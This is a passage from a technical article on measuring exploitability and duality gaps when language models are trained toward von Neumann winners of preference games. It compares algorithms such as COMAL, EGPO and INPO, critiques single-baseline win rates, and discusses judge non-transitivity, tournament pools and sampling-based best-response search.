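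The corrected figure still does not bound the ordinary gap, which is the quantity we want to measure. At β = 0.01, a small regularised gap leaves long answers almost unconstrained. EGPO's second theorem bounds the ordinary gap by using a uniform reference policy and β = δ / (4 log n). With the same correction, its proof gives about three million exact updates for δ = 0.1.

The theorem allows for noise, in the form of an independent error in each response's estimated win rate, but this noise adds a term that doesn't shrink with training. In the corrected version with β = 0.01, keeping that term below 0.1 requires an error variance of about 10⁻⁹. An evaluator would need some 240 million comparisons to estimate one win rate that accurately, and every update needs such an estimate for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts. The number of updates is therefore a weakness of the theorem that can be fixed, but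 the need to evaluate every response can't be.

### Computing the gap when the responses can be listed

In a small game, none of this is necessary because the gap can be computed directly. The preferences form a table A whose entry in row y and column y' is P(y beats y'). Multiplying A by the column of π's probabilities gives the win rate of every response against π, and the largest win rate gives the exploitability and the gap. For 100 responses, this takes 4,950 preference probabilities and 10,000 multiplications.

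Finding a von Neumann winner takes a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise v, subject to
sum over y of π(y) P(y beats y') ≥ v for every y'
sum over y of π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every y

The constraints require π to win at least a fraction v of the time against every response, and therefore against every policy. The optimal v is always one half, and every π that reaches it is a von Neumann winner. Standard software quickly solves such problems with hundreds of responses.

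A game can have many winners, and the solver returns only one. If all responses tie, for example, every policy is a winner, including those far from the solver's answer. The gap is therefore a safer test than the distance to a computed winner. It also doesn't depend on the training method, so it can reveal errors in an algorithm's proof or code.

### What happens in the simulated games

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compare several algorithms on the three-response game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With exact win rates, mirror descent moves away from the winner and its gap stays large, as the calculation above predicts. COMAL reaches the winner in a run that updates the reference policy 200 times, with 25 mirror-descent steps between updates.

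The next experiments give the algorithms only sampled preferences, with plenty of samples in each iteration. Iterative IPO, which uses a variant of the DPO loss designed for general preferences, is equivalent to mirror descent apart from sampling error, and it cycles in the same way. SPPO does too. Iterative DPO swings more widely. In each round, it moves almost all the probability to the currently winning response. The new comparisons then favour the response that beats this one, and the process repeats.

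INPO converges to the regularised solution for β = 0.1 rather than to the winner. That solution has an exploitability of only 0.03, so converging to the wrong point is a much smaller failure here than cycling between policies with exploitabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The small error is partly luck, since a stronger penalty or a worse starting policy would leave INPO further from the winner. INPO also converges with a step size of 0.3, although the theorem permits at most 0.196 at this β, so breaking a theorem's conditions does not necessarily prevent convergence.

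Zhou and colleagues plot the regularised gap at several values of β. EGPO's curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts, until it reaches their numerical floor of 10⁻⁶. Its advantage is greatest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty in the experiments they highlight and the closest to the original game. At larger values, mirror descent does about equally well, even though they credit it only with convergence of the average. Nash-MD levels off at a higher gap, and a policy-gradient version of it converges only when β is large. These curves are good evidence of how quickly each algorithm solves the regularised game, but they don't measure the ordinary gap.

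Chen and colleagues measure the ordinary gap in games with 10 and 100 responses. They build most of these games around one or more randomly chosen winners that give every response positive probability, so those games satisfy the theorem's assumption. In the 10-response games, where the policy is a table of probabilities, OMWU's gap shrinks geometrically in every game. The regularised methods, run with β = 0.001, stop improving at a level that depends on β. For penalised mirror descent, the last checkpoint's gap differs sharply from that of the average.

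Wang and colleagues also plot the duality gap for Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. They report that the last policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converge poorly even in this game. The result supports the general point about last checkpoints, but Kuhn poker is not a preference game because it has hidden cards and gives its two players different roles.

### Between the theorem and the training run

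In the 100-response games, Chen and colleagues replace the table with a small neural network. OMWU still beats the alternatives, though its gap is noisier than the theory suggests. SPPO, MPO and ONPO all fail to converge in both these games and the smaller ones, despite an extensive search over settings. Each of their updates requires solving an inner optimisation problem. The proofs assume this problem is solved, but the experiments take ten gradient steps on it. More steps might help, but these methods already take three to ten times as long to run as the others. This is the clearest case in these papers of methods with a proved convergence guarantee failing to converge when run.

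MPO departs from its theorem in another way. In the theory, both players keep adapting while the magnet stays fixed. To save memory, Wang and colleagues let the model train against a frozen copy of itself and replace that copy only when they replace the magnet. Call the frozen policy π_ref. With exact updates to a table of probabilities, every policy reached before the next replacement is proportional to:

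π_ref(y) exp(s P(y beats π_ref))

for some s between 0 and 1/β. This is a single mirror-descent step of size s in the original game. Repeating such steps moves the policy away from the winner in the three-response game, so the convergence theorem does not apply to the algorithm as they run it. MPO may still produce better models, and in their own evaluations it does, but improvement over a starting model is a different property from a small gap.

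Even the neural network in the 100-response games is much simpler than a language model. It has three layers with ten hidden units, takes random noise in place of a prompt, and chooses among 100 options that the experimenters can list. A language model builds its answer token by token, and an update that makes one text more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try OMWU on a language model. The EGPO, COMAL and MPO papers do train language models, but for those models they report win rates and benchmark scores instead of gaps.

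## Win rates against a fixed baseline and what they miss

Papers on game-based training usually report a win rate against one fixed baseline instead of the gap, because the win rate is easy to measure. A low win rate proves that a policy is exploitable, but a policy with a high win rate may still lose to responses other than the baseline. In the three-response game, a policy can win 90% of the time against the baseline and lose 80% of the time to another response, while the exact von Neumann winner beats the baseline only 50% of the time.

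### How the usual evaluation works

The model generates one answer to each prompt in a fixed set, and a judge compares it with the baseline's answer. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, with a draw counting as half a win. For a policy π and a baseline b, this estimates the win rate P(π beats b).

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The usual score includes a statistical correction for the judge's bias towards longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which consists of technical questions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

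Zhang and colleagues define the duality gap and prove bounds on it for INPO, but they evaluate the trained model on benchmarks like these. They start from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, and all three training methods in the table use the same preference model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
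| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Hosseini and colleagues also prove bounds on the gap and report win rates. They draw 100 prompts from each of three datasets and use the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare each response with the dataset's reference answer. With 64 candidate responses per prompt, Best-of-Nash raises the base model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarisation, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback.

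The summarisation score climbs steadily as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 64. Hosseini and colleagues take this to confirm that more candidates bring the policy closer to equilibrium. But the score would climb for any method that gets better at beating the reference summaries, whether or not its policy becomes harder to beat.

### A 90% score for an exploitable policy

In the three-response game, b usually beats a, c usually beats b, and a usually beats c. The table gives the score of five policies against each possible baseline.

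| Policy | Score against a | Score against b | Score against c | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 10% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Always b | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Always c | 20% | 90% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Uniform | 53% | 50% | 47% | 0.033 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With b as the baseline, "always c" has the highest win rate, 90%, even though "always a" beats it 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner scores 50%. Each of the three single-response policies ranks first against one baseline and last against another, while the von Neumann winner never ranks first.

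Optimising for the benchmark makes this worse. The policy with the highest score is the best response to the baseline, and its score doesn't depend on how it performs against other opponents. If a developer with b as the baseline replaces the uniform policy with "always c", the score rises from 50% to 90%, but exploitability also rises, from 0.033 to 0.30.

### What a baseline score proves

The baseline is itself one of the competitors that could play against π, so the best response wins at least as often as the baseline does:

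exploitability(π) ≥ P(b beats π) − 1/2 = 1/2 − P(π beats b)

If a model's win rate against the baseline is below one half, its exploitability is at least the difference. INPO's 37.8% on Arena-Hard implies an exploitability of at least 0.12 and a duality gap of at least 0.24, for that judge and those prompts, ignoring sampling error. The starting model's 10.2% implies an exploitability of at least 0.40. These bounds don't prove that training reduced exploitability, because INPO's true figure could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.5. They also don't show that INPO failed to solve its own game, which is regularised and has a different judge. The AlpacaEval scores don't give such a direct bound, because they are corrected for length and so are not plain win rates.

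If the score is above one half, the right-hand side is negative and the bound gives no information. A policy that always beats the baseline may be unbeatable, or it may always lose to some other competitor.

Separate win rates for each prompt can reveal more. A competitor can give the baseline's answer on prompts where the baseline wins and copy π on the rest, so:

exploitability(π) ≥ average over prompts of max(0, 1/2 − P(π beats b | x))

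A policy that wins 80% of the time against the baseline on three quarters of the prompts and 30% on the rest has an overall win rate of 67.5%, but its exploitability is at least 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Estimating this bound takes many sampled answers and verdicts for each prompt. With only one of each, every loss would look like a win rate of zero, and the estimate would be far too high.

### Why the measure works when each response has a score

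The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, gives each response a score r(y) and makes the log-odds of winning equal to the difference in scores:

log [P(y beats y') / P(y' beats y)] = r(y) − r(y')

If two responses face the same baseline, subtracting their log-odds cancels the baseline's score. For example, if one response beats the baseline 60% of the time and another beats it 70% of the time, the model predicts that the second beats the first 61% of the time. The response with the highest score does best against every baseline and is also the von Neumann winner, so maximising the win rate against any baseline leads to the right policy.

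Even here, a baseline score does not measure exploitability, which also depends on how good the best possible response is. Suppose a policy always gives a response that beats the baseline 60% of the time. Its exploitability is about 0.05 if the best response beats the baseline 65% of the time, and 0.43 if the best response beats it 95% of the time.

### Cycles and milder departures

Preferences can depart from the Bradley–Terry model without forming cycles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, studies the condition that rules cycles out. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. In a finite game that satisfies this condition, at least one response is unbeaten, so that response alone is a von Neumann winner.

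A fixed baseline can be unreliable even when preferences have no cycles. Suppose response s beats response t 90% of the time and the baseline 60% of the time, while t beats the baseline 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and s is the von Neumann winner because it beats both. But t scores higher against the baseline, even though its exploitability is 0.4.

Ranking single responses by their scores against the baseline requires strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use this condition in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* to test for a single underlying ordering.

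To see why this is enough, suppose A beats B at least half the time. If B also beats the baseline at least half the time, the condition implies that A scores at least as high as B. If the baseline beats both more than half the time, the condition implies that it beats B at least as often as it beats A, so A again scores at least as high. In the remaining case, A scores at least one half and B scores below one half. The baseline may therefore give A and B the same score, but it never scores B above A.

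The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. The example with s and t satisfies only the weak one, and the three-response game satisfies neither.

### How often one judge's preferences cycle

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests these assumptions on 20 chat models and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge compares every pair of answers twice in each order, and its preference is the average of the four results. For four selected triples of models, the paper reports the share of prompts on which the three pairwise preferences are inconsistent.

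In its main figures, the study treats any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and counts inconsistencies that involve ties. For example, if A beats B but both tie with C, the triple counts as non-transitive even though it contains no cycle. The study also gives results without the tie band, where essentially all the remaining inconsistencies are true cycles.

| Models in the triple | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
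|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different in strength | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One clearly stronger, two similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one clearly weaker | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

If the judge tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures of 21% to 23% are numerically close to that, but almost all of these cases involve ties. Its verdicts depend so heavily on the order of the answers that averaging the two orders often gives a preference near one half.

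With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, both measures are highest when the three models are similar. For that triple, the judge's preferences are inconsistent on 68 of the 805 prompts and form true cycles on 23. The order of the answers changed at least one verdict on 67 of those 68 prompts. Asking the judge to reason before deciding raises the number of true cycles from 23 to 47.

These results show that cycles occur on individual prompts, but not that they are common or strong. A cycle at preferences of 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99, though only the second would make each response in it highly exploitable. The study also compares just one response per model, so it can't detect cycles among other responses the models could have given.

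### Rankings that change with the baseline

When the study averages GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, it finds no cycles among the 20 models. If the judge sees each pair only once, with its two responses in random order, one cycle appears, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beats Yi-34B-Chat, which beats Claude 3 Opus, which beats Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

The choice of baseline affects the ranking. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn gives 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models hold the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of models keep their position between two of these rankings. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tie head to head, but GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o only 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude is the baseline.

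Such shifts can occur even when preferences between individual answers are transitive. Suppose Bradley–Terry scores govern every comparison. Model A's answers always score 0, while model B's score 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. The two models tie head to head. Against a weak baseline that always scores −2, A wins 88% of the time and B wins 74%. Against a strong baseline that always scores 2, A wins 12% and B wins 26%. The ranking reverses because averaging win rates over prompts is not the same as averaging scores.

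Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles, so a lack of cycles between whole models doesn't imply low exploitability. For example, three models could form a cycle on every prompt, with each winner preferred 90% of the time, but with the cycle reversed on half the prompts. Each pair would then have an average win rate of 50%. But a competitor could beat any one of the models 90% of the time by giving the answer of whichever other model beats it on each prompt, so each model would have an exploitability of 0.4.

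Even for whole models, failing to detect a cycle is weak evidence that none exists. Toyoda therefore proposes a test that assumes a cycle exists unless the data rule it out. By a rough calculation, if each of three models beats every lower-ranked one 55% of the time, the test needs about 420 comparisons per pair for an even chance of ruling out a cycle at the 5% level. If the win rate is 52%, it needs about 2,600.

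### Newer judges

Later studies also find cycles with other judges, though their rates are not directly comparable. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples form cycles, depending on the judge. But each document has 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents contain at least one cycle. On other criteria, that share reaches 67%. Cycles can therefore occur on many prompts even when only a small share of triples form them, and each additional response creates more triples.

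Gupta and Kumar interpret the violations as sparse noise, partly because removing cycles from the rankings does not consistently improve agreement with human scores. This is plausible for summaries of nearly equal quality, where a few noisy verdicts can produce a cycle. To test for more than noise, Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to repeatedly compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Even with the prompt wording and option order fixed, the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in ways that a single noisy ordering cannot explain.

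In many of their cases, a mixture of several consistent orderings explains the choices better, so a single model can produce cycles just as Condorcet's population of voters does. The result shows that a judge can be inconsistent in a structured way, but these choices are quite different from comparing chat responses, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is in benchmarks.

Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

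*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses connected by a loop of wins and ties, rather than the share of triples that form cycles. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three count, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a von Neumann winner would need to randomise.

### Human votes

The largest body of human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyse 1.8 million votes on 129 models and find a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model. Votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the models' scores predict. The log-odds are 1.37 times the predicted value for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes from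 the same generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. Llama 3 70B wins 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against others imply 60.3%.

This pattern doesn't create cycles, because the model with the higher score remains the favourite. Bakshi and colleagues also fit a model that allows cycles, but it predicts new votes almost no better. Correcting for related models barely changes the leaderboard. So one score per model describes these human votes well, and baseline win rates should usually put chat models in roughly the right order.

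This is much weaker than showing that any of those models is hard to exploit. The votes are averaged over people and prompts, and nobody built the 129 models to beat one another. A best response can use a different answer for each prompt, including answers that none of these models would give.

The departure does affect one common choice of baseline, the previous version of the same model. Suppose a new version and an unrelated rival are equally strong, each 0.4 above the old version in Bradley–Terry score. The rival beats the old version 60% of the time, but with the multiplier of 1.37, the new version beats the old one 63% of the time. The new version therefore appears stronger than the rival, even though the two would tie head to head.

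## Tournaments among a pool of models

A win rate against one baseline shows that a model is exploitable only if the model loses to that baseline. A tournament tests each model against more opponents. Every model in a pool answers the same prompts, and a judge compares the answers of each pair of models to produce a table of win rates. A model's lowest win rate gives a lower bound on its exploitability, and the table defines a small game that a linear program can solve exactly.

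### Pool exploitability

Suppose the pool contains the models π_1 to π_K, and π is one of them. Its pool exploitability is the largest margin above one half by which any member beats it:

pool exploitability(π) = max over j of P(π_j beats π) − 1/2

Like exploitability, this quantity can't be negative, and the opponent gains nothing by mixing several members of the pool. It can't exceed the exploitability, because a best response can be any policy, including any pool member.

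Adding a model to the pool can raise pool exploitability but never lower it, as with any wider choice of competitors. In the three-response game, suppose the pool contains only "always a" and "always b". Response b beats a 90% of the time, so "always b" has a pool exploitability of zero. Adding "always c" raises the pool exploitability of "always b" to 0.4, which is its true exploitability.

### COMAL's table

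Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B by several methods and played the best checkpoints against each other on AlpacaEval prompts. INPO-Small uses weaker regularisation than INPO-Large. The table gives the row model's win rate against the column model in percent, and pool exploitability in percentage points.

| | Starting model | DPO | IPO | Iterative IPO | INPO-Large | INPO-Small | COMAL | Pool exploitability |
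|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 5.9 |
| INPO-Large | 77.0 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| INPO-Small | 73.7 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| COMAL | 74.5 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 0 |

COMAL beats every other model, so its pool exploitability is zero. If the models were ranked only by their win rate against the starting model, INPO-Large would come first, with 77.0% to COMAL's 74.5%, even though it loses to COMAL.

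A model's average win rate is a less stable summary than its worst win rate because the average depends on how many weak models the pool contains. COMAL has the highest average here, but adding eight more copies of the starting model to the pool would put INPO-Large ahead without changing any pool exploitability in the table.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. The percentages match whole numbers of wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and with that many prompts the standard error for a close match is about 1.8 points. COMAL's 51.3% against INPO-Small would be 413 wins to 392, a lead that chance could easily produce. Its leads over INPO-Large and iterative IPO are about three standard errors. The difference between 77.0% and 74.5% against the starting model is only 20 prompts, so the two models may be level on that measure.

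Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also played the final checkpoints against each other. COMAL again beats all the others, but pool exploitability is now 4.5 points for iterative IPO, 6.8 for INPO-Small and 8.4 for INPO-Large. The average win rates of these three models differ by at most 0.3 points, so the averages do not reflect the spread in their worst results.

### EGPO's table

Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with six algorithms and saved a checkpoint after each of ten epochs. They kept the two checkpoints per algorithm that did best against the reference policy, rather than playing all 60 against each other, which would have taken 1,770 pairings. The table shows the better of the two for each algorithm, with pool exploitability calculated among these six models and the reference policy.

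| | Reference policy | Nash-MD | MPO | EGPO | Pool exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| MPO | 71.9 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| Nash-MD | 72.9 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 4.2 |
| Mirror descent with a penalty | 72.8 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Online IPO | 66.8 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 35.2 | 14.8 |
| Policy-gradient Nash-MD | 55.2 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 23.6 |

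Each model in the table beats every model below it, and all of them beat the reference policy, so there is no cycle and EGPO is the pool's only winner. Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy.

The results conflict with giving each model a single score. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two win rates against the reference policy predicts that MPO would beat Nash-MD about 49% of the time, but the measured rate is 52.7%. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, but strong stochastic transitivity fails by one percentage point.

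Even that mismatch may be noise. Zhou and colleagues used 100 prompts with 10 answers each. Across the four pairings of an MPO checkpoint with a Nash-MD checkpoint, MPO leads by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The 1,000 comparisons behind each figure are not independent, because each prompt is used ten times. If the true win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 prompts give a standard error of at least 2 points, however many answers each model writes. The four pairings also share prompts and answers, so their agreement is little extra evidence that MPO's lead is real.

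The same caution applies to EGPO's leads over MPO, which range from 0.6 to 3.1 points. Another limitation is how Zhou and colleagues chose the entrants. They would have excluded a checkpoint with a mediocre score against the reference policy, even if it might have beaten EGPO.

### A pool whose winner is a mixture

The original Nash-MD paper has a larger table that compares 14 summarisation models, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Each win rate is estimated from 2,000 samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of at most ±2.3 points. Six of the models are enough to show the pattern. The "best response" is a model trained only to beat the starting model, "averaged weights" is a network whose weights are a moving average over training, and the Nash-MD entry is the strongest of six versions.

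| | Starting model | Best response | RLHF | Self-play | Averaged weights | Nash-MD | Pool exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 98.2 | 83.7 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Averaged weights | 98.0 | 77.4 | 51.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Self-play | 98.3 | 78.9 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| RLHF | 99.0 | 85.2 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 9.8 |
| Best response | 94.3 | 50.0 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 35.2 |

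Here the starting model is nearly useless as a baseline. Twelve of the 13 trained models beat it more than 96% of the time. RLHF has the highest score against it but loses to Nash-MD 60% of the time. The best response beats the starting model 94% of the time but loses to RLHF 85% of the time.

In the pool's own game, each player chooses a probability distribution over the models instead of over texts. Solving the linear program for a small game gives the winning mixture. When one model beats all the others, as in the three full pools above, the mixture is that model alone.

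Removing the six versions of Nash-MD leaves eight models, three of which form a cycle. RLHF beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats the averaged weights 51.2% of the time, and the averaged weights beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. The other five models lose to all three. As in the three-response game, the winning mixture plays each model in the cycle in proportion to the margin between the other two, so it plays RLHF 36% of the time, self-play 30% and the averaged weights 33%. No model in the pool of eight beats this mixture.

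Nash-MD beats the mixture 58% of the time, so putting the six versions back in the pool raises the mixture's pool exploitability from zero to 8 points. RLHF's rises from 1.0 to 9.8 points.

The cycle is doubtful, because all three margins are well inside the confidence interval. If the model with averaged weights had won 50.1% of the time against self-play instead of 48.8%, the winning mixture would have consisted of that model alone. A small change in one win rate can therefore change a pool's winning mixture completely, but it changes the pool exploitabilities by no more than the change in the win rate.

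### Why sibling checkpoints are weak evidence

The models in each of these pools are closely related. Those compared with COMAL all start from the same fine-tuned model and learn from the same preference model, and COMAL's first 12 training iterations are the same as INPO-Small's. The models compared with EGPO also share a starting model and a judge. In the Nash-MD pool, every model starts from the same network, and only the RLHF model learns from a different model of the preferences.

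Opponents that behave like π can't beat it by much, even if π is easy to beat. For example, suppose π is "always b" in the three-response game, and every policy in the pool gives b at least 98% of the time. The strongest possible member gives c the other 2% of the time, and beats π 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 50.8% of the time. So π's pool exploitability is at most 0.008, although its exploitability is 0.4.

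Adding more siblings doesn't help if they all avoid response c. For language models, c might be a format or tone that the judge prefers but no model in the family has learned to use. Close results among siblings would then be expected whether or not the models are near the von Neumann winner.

### Choosing an opponent for each prompt

The prompt-by-prompt bound for a single baseline extends to a pool, with the opponent free to pick a different member for each prompt:

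exploitability(π) ≥ average over prompts of [max over j of P(π_j beats π | x)] − 1/2

Ma and colleagues give an example of why this freedom matters. When they combine the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 beats every other model in their pool. But on some individual problems, the winning mixture gives GPT-5 no weight.

This bound requires win rates for every prompt, but public votes are far too sparse to provide them. In one human-vote dataset that Ma and colleagues analyse, 17,480 votes between 15 models cover 17,296 different prompts, so most prompts have a single vote on one of the 105 possible pairs of models.

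Their method, NashEval, fills the gaps by learning to predict votes from the prompt. Any error in these predictions would pass straight into the game, so NashEval corrects them with the votes that users did cast. For one pair of models and one prompt, the corrected result is:

prediction + (shown / probability of showing the pair) × (vote − prediction)

Here "shown" is 1 if the site offered that pair to the voter and 0 otherwise. Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time on some kind of prompt, the prediction is 50%, and the site shows this pair for a tenth of such prompts. Each vote then counts ten times, so the correction averages 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 points and brings the estimate to 60%. If NashEval wrongly estimates the probability of showing the pair as 12.5%, each vote counts eight times and the correction averages 8 points. This leaves an error of 2 points, compared with 10 without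 the correction.

The correction assumes that every pair has some chance of appearing and that, for a given prompt, the choice of pair doesn't depend on how the voter would vote. It also adds noise, because a vote on a pair that the site shows 1% of the time gets a weight of 100.

Finally, NashEval minimises a regularised gap in the corrected game to train a network that maps each prompt to a mixture over the pool. This avoids solving a separate game for every prompt.

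Ma and colleagues test it on RouterBench, using ten language models, 8,742 prompts and three judges. They also test it on five driving agents under 256 reward settings. The table shows their exploitability figures converted to percentage points above one half. The opponent may choose a different pool member for each prompt or setting.

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 19.0 | 3.3 |
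| NashEval without the correction | 19.9 | 3.4 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt, corrected | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| One mixture for all prompts | 21.2 | 5.3 |

NashEval has the lowest exploitability in both tests, but the correction contributes little. It lowers exploitability by 0.9 points for the language models, and for the driving agents the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper also states that NashEval beats every alternative head to head, but its results put uncorrected Bradley–Terry scores 0.7 points ahead on RouterBench, unless a minus sign is missing.

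The absolute win rates are more striking than the ranking. On RouterBench, an opponent who knows the best reply for each prompt beats NashEval's mixture 69% of the time, choosing from the same ten models. This is partly because there are only three judges. Without ties, every majority is at least two to one, so choosing the wrong model lowers the mixture's win rate on that prompt by at least 17 points.

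### Which matches to play

A full round robin among K models has K(K − 1)/2 pairings, which is 190 for the 20 models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. With 805 prompts and four verdicts per pair of answers, the judge must give about 612,000 verdicts.

The same study proposes a design that needs fewer matches, based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first plays one opponent, gets a provisional Bradley–Terry score, and then plays models near that score, much like a binary search. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 19. The resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena's human ranking almost as well as those from a full round robin. Both agree with it better than AlpacaEval's ranking, which uses win rate against one baseline.

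This design ranks models well but is poorly suited to finding exploitability, because it uses scores to decide which matches are informative, and the opponent we want to find is one whose score doesn't predict its result against π. If just one of 19 opponents beats π and the tournament tries only five, even a random choice would miss it about three times in four. Filling in the unplayed matches from the Bradley–Terry scores doesn't help, since the Bradley–Terry model assumes there are no cycles.

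Measuring the pool exploitability of a single model takes K − 1 pairings, one for each opponent. A full round robin is needed only to solve the pool's game or compare all the members.

Taking the maximum over opponents biases the estimate upward. Suppose π truly ties with 12 opponents, and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.8 points. The best of the 12 will appear to beat π by about 2.9 points on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the prompts to pick the strongest opponent and the other half to measure its win rate. This gives an unbiased estimate of that opponent's margin over π, which is a lower bound on the largest margin any opponent has.

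### Which opponents to include

Checkpoints from across the whole training run belong in the pool, not just the latest ones. If training in the three-response game moves from "always a" to "always b" to "always c", each new checkpoint beats the previous one 90% of the time, but the final checkpoint loses to the first 80% of the time. Including the early checkpoints would reveal this loss without extra training.

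In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use past checkpoints as opponents during training. They argue that a single opponent makes training oscillate and fits the policy to too narrow a range of behaviour. They also define a duality gap for a fixed set of opponents, which differs from exploitability because it measures how much better another policy could do than π against those opponents only. If the only opponent is "always b" and there is no penalty, "always c" has a duality gap of zero but an exploitability of 0.3.

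As well as its own earlier versions, π should play against models that differ from it in ways the judge might reward. Models from other developers, trained with different data and preference models, are more likely to have strengths that π and its earlier versions all lack. Changing the decoding settings or asking for longer, shorter or more cautious answers produces more opponents with little effort. The reference policy is also worth including, though it will rarely be the strongest opponent after successful training.

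A frontier model would probably beat a two-billion-parameter model on most prompts. Its win rate would be a valid lower bound, but it would mainly reflect the small model's limited ability and would hide any difference between training methods. Reporting one figure for opponents of similar size and another for the full pool keeps both the comparison between training methods and the lower bound.

Nobody built any of these opponents to beat π, so they may not expose weaknesses that an opponent trained against a frozen copy of π could learn to exploit.

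## Searching for a best response by sampling

The simplest way for an evaluator to build a competitor to π is to sample many candidate responses to each prompt and keep the one that does best against π. This requires only the ability to sample from π, with no training or access to its weights. It works because a best response gives a single text on each prompt, so the search can run one prompt at a time.

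### The procedure

For each prompt:

1. Draw N candidate responses.
2. Draw M responses from π, using the decoding settings that users will get.
3. Ask the judge to compare every candidate with every one of the M responses, in both orders, and average the verdicts for each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest average.
5. Draw M new responses from π and ask the judge to compare the chosen candidate with each of them, again in both orders.

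The estimate is the average score from step 5 over all prompts, minus one half.

Steps 1 to 4 define a competitor that is slow but gives a response to every prompt, and step 5 estimates its win rate against π without bias. No competitor can beat π more often than the best response does, so on average the estimate is at most the exploitability.

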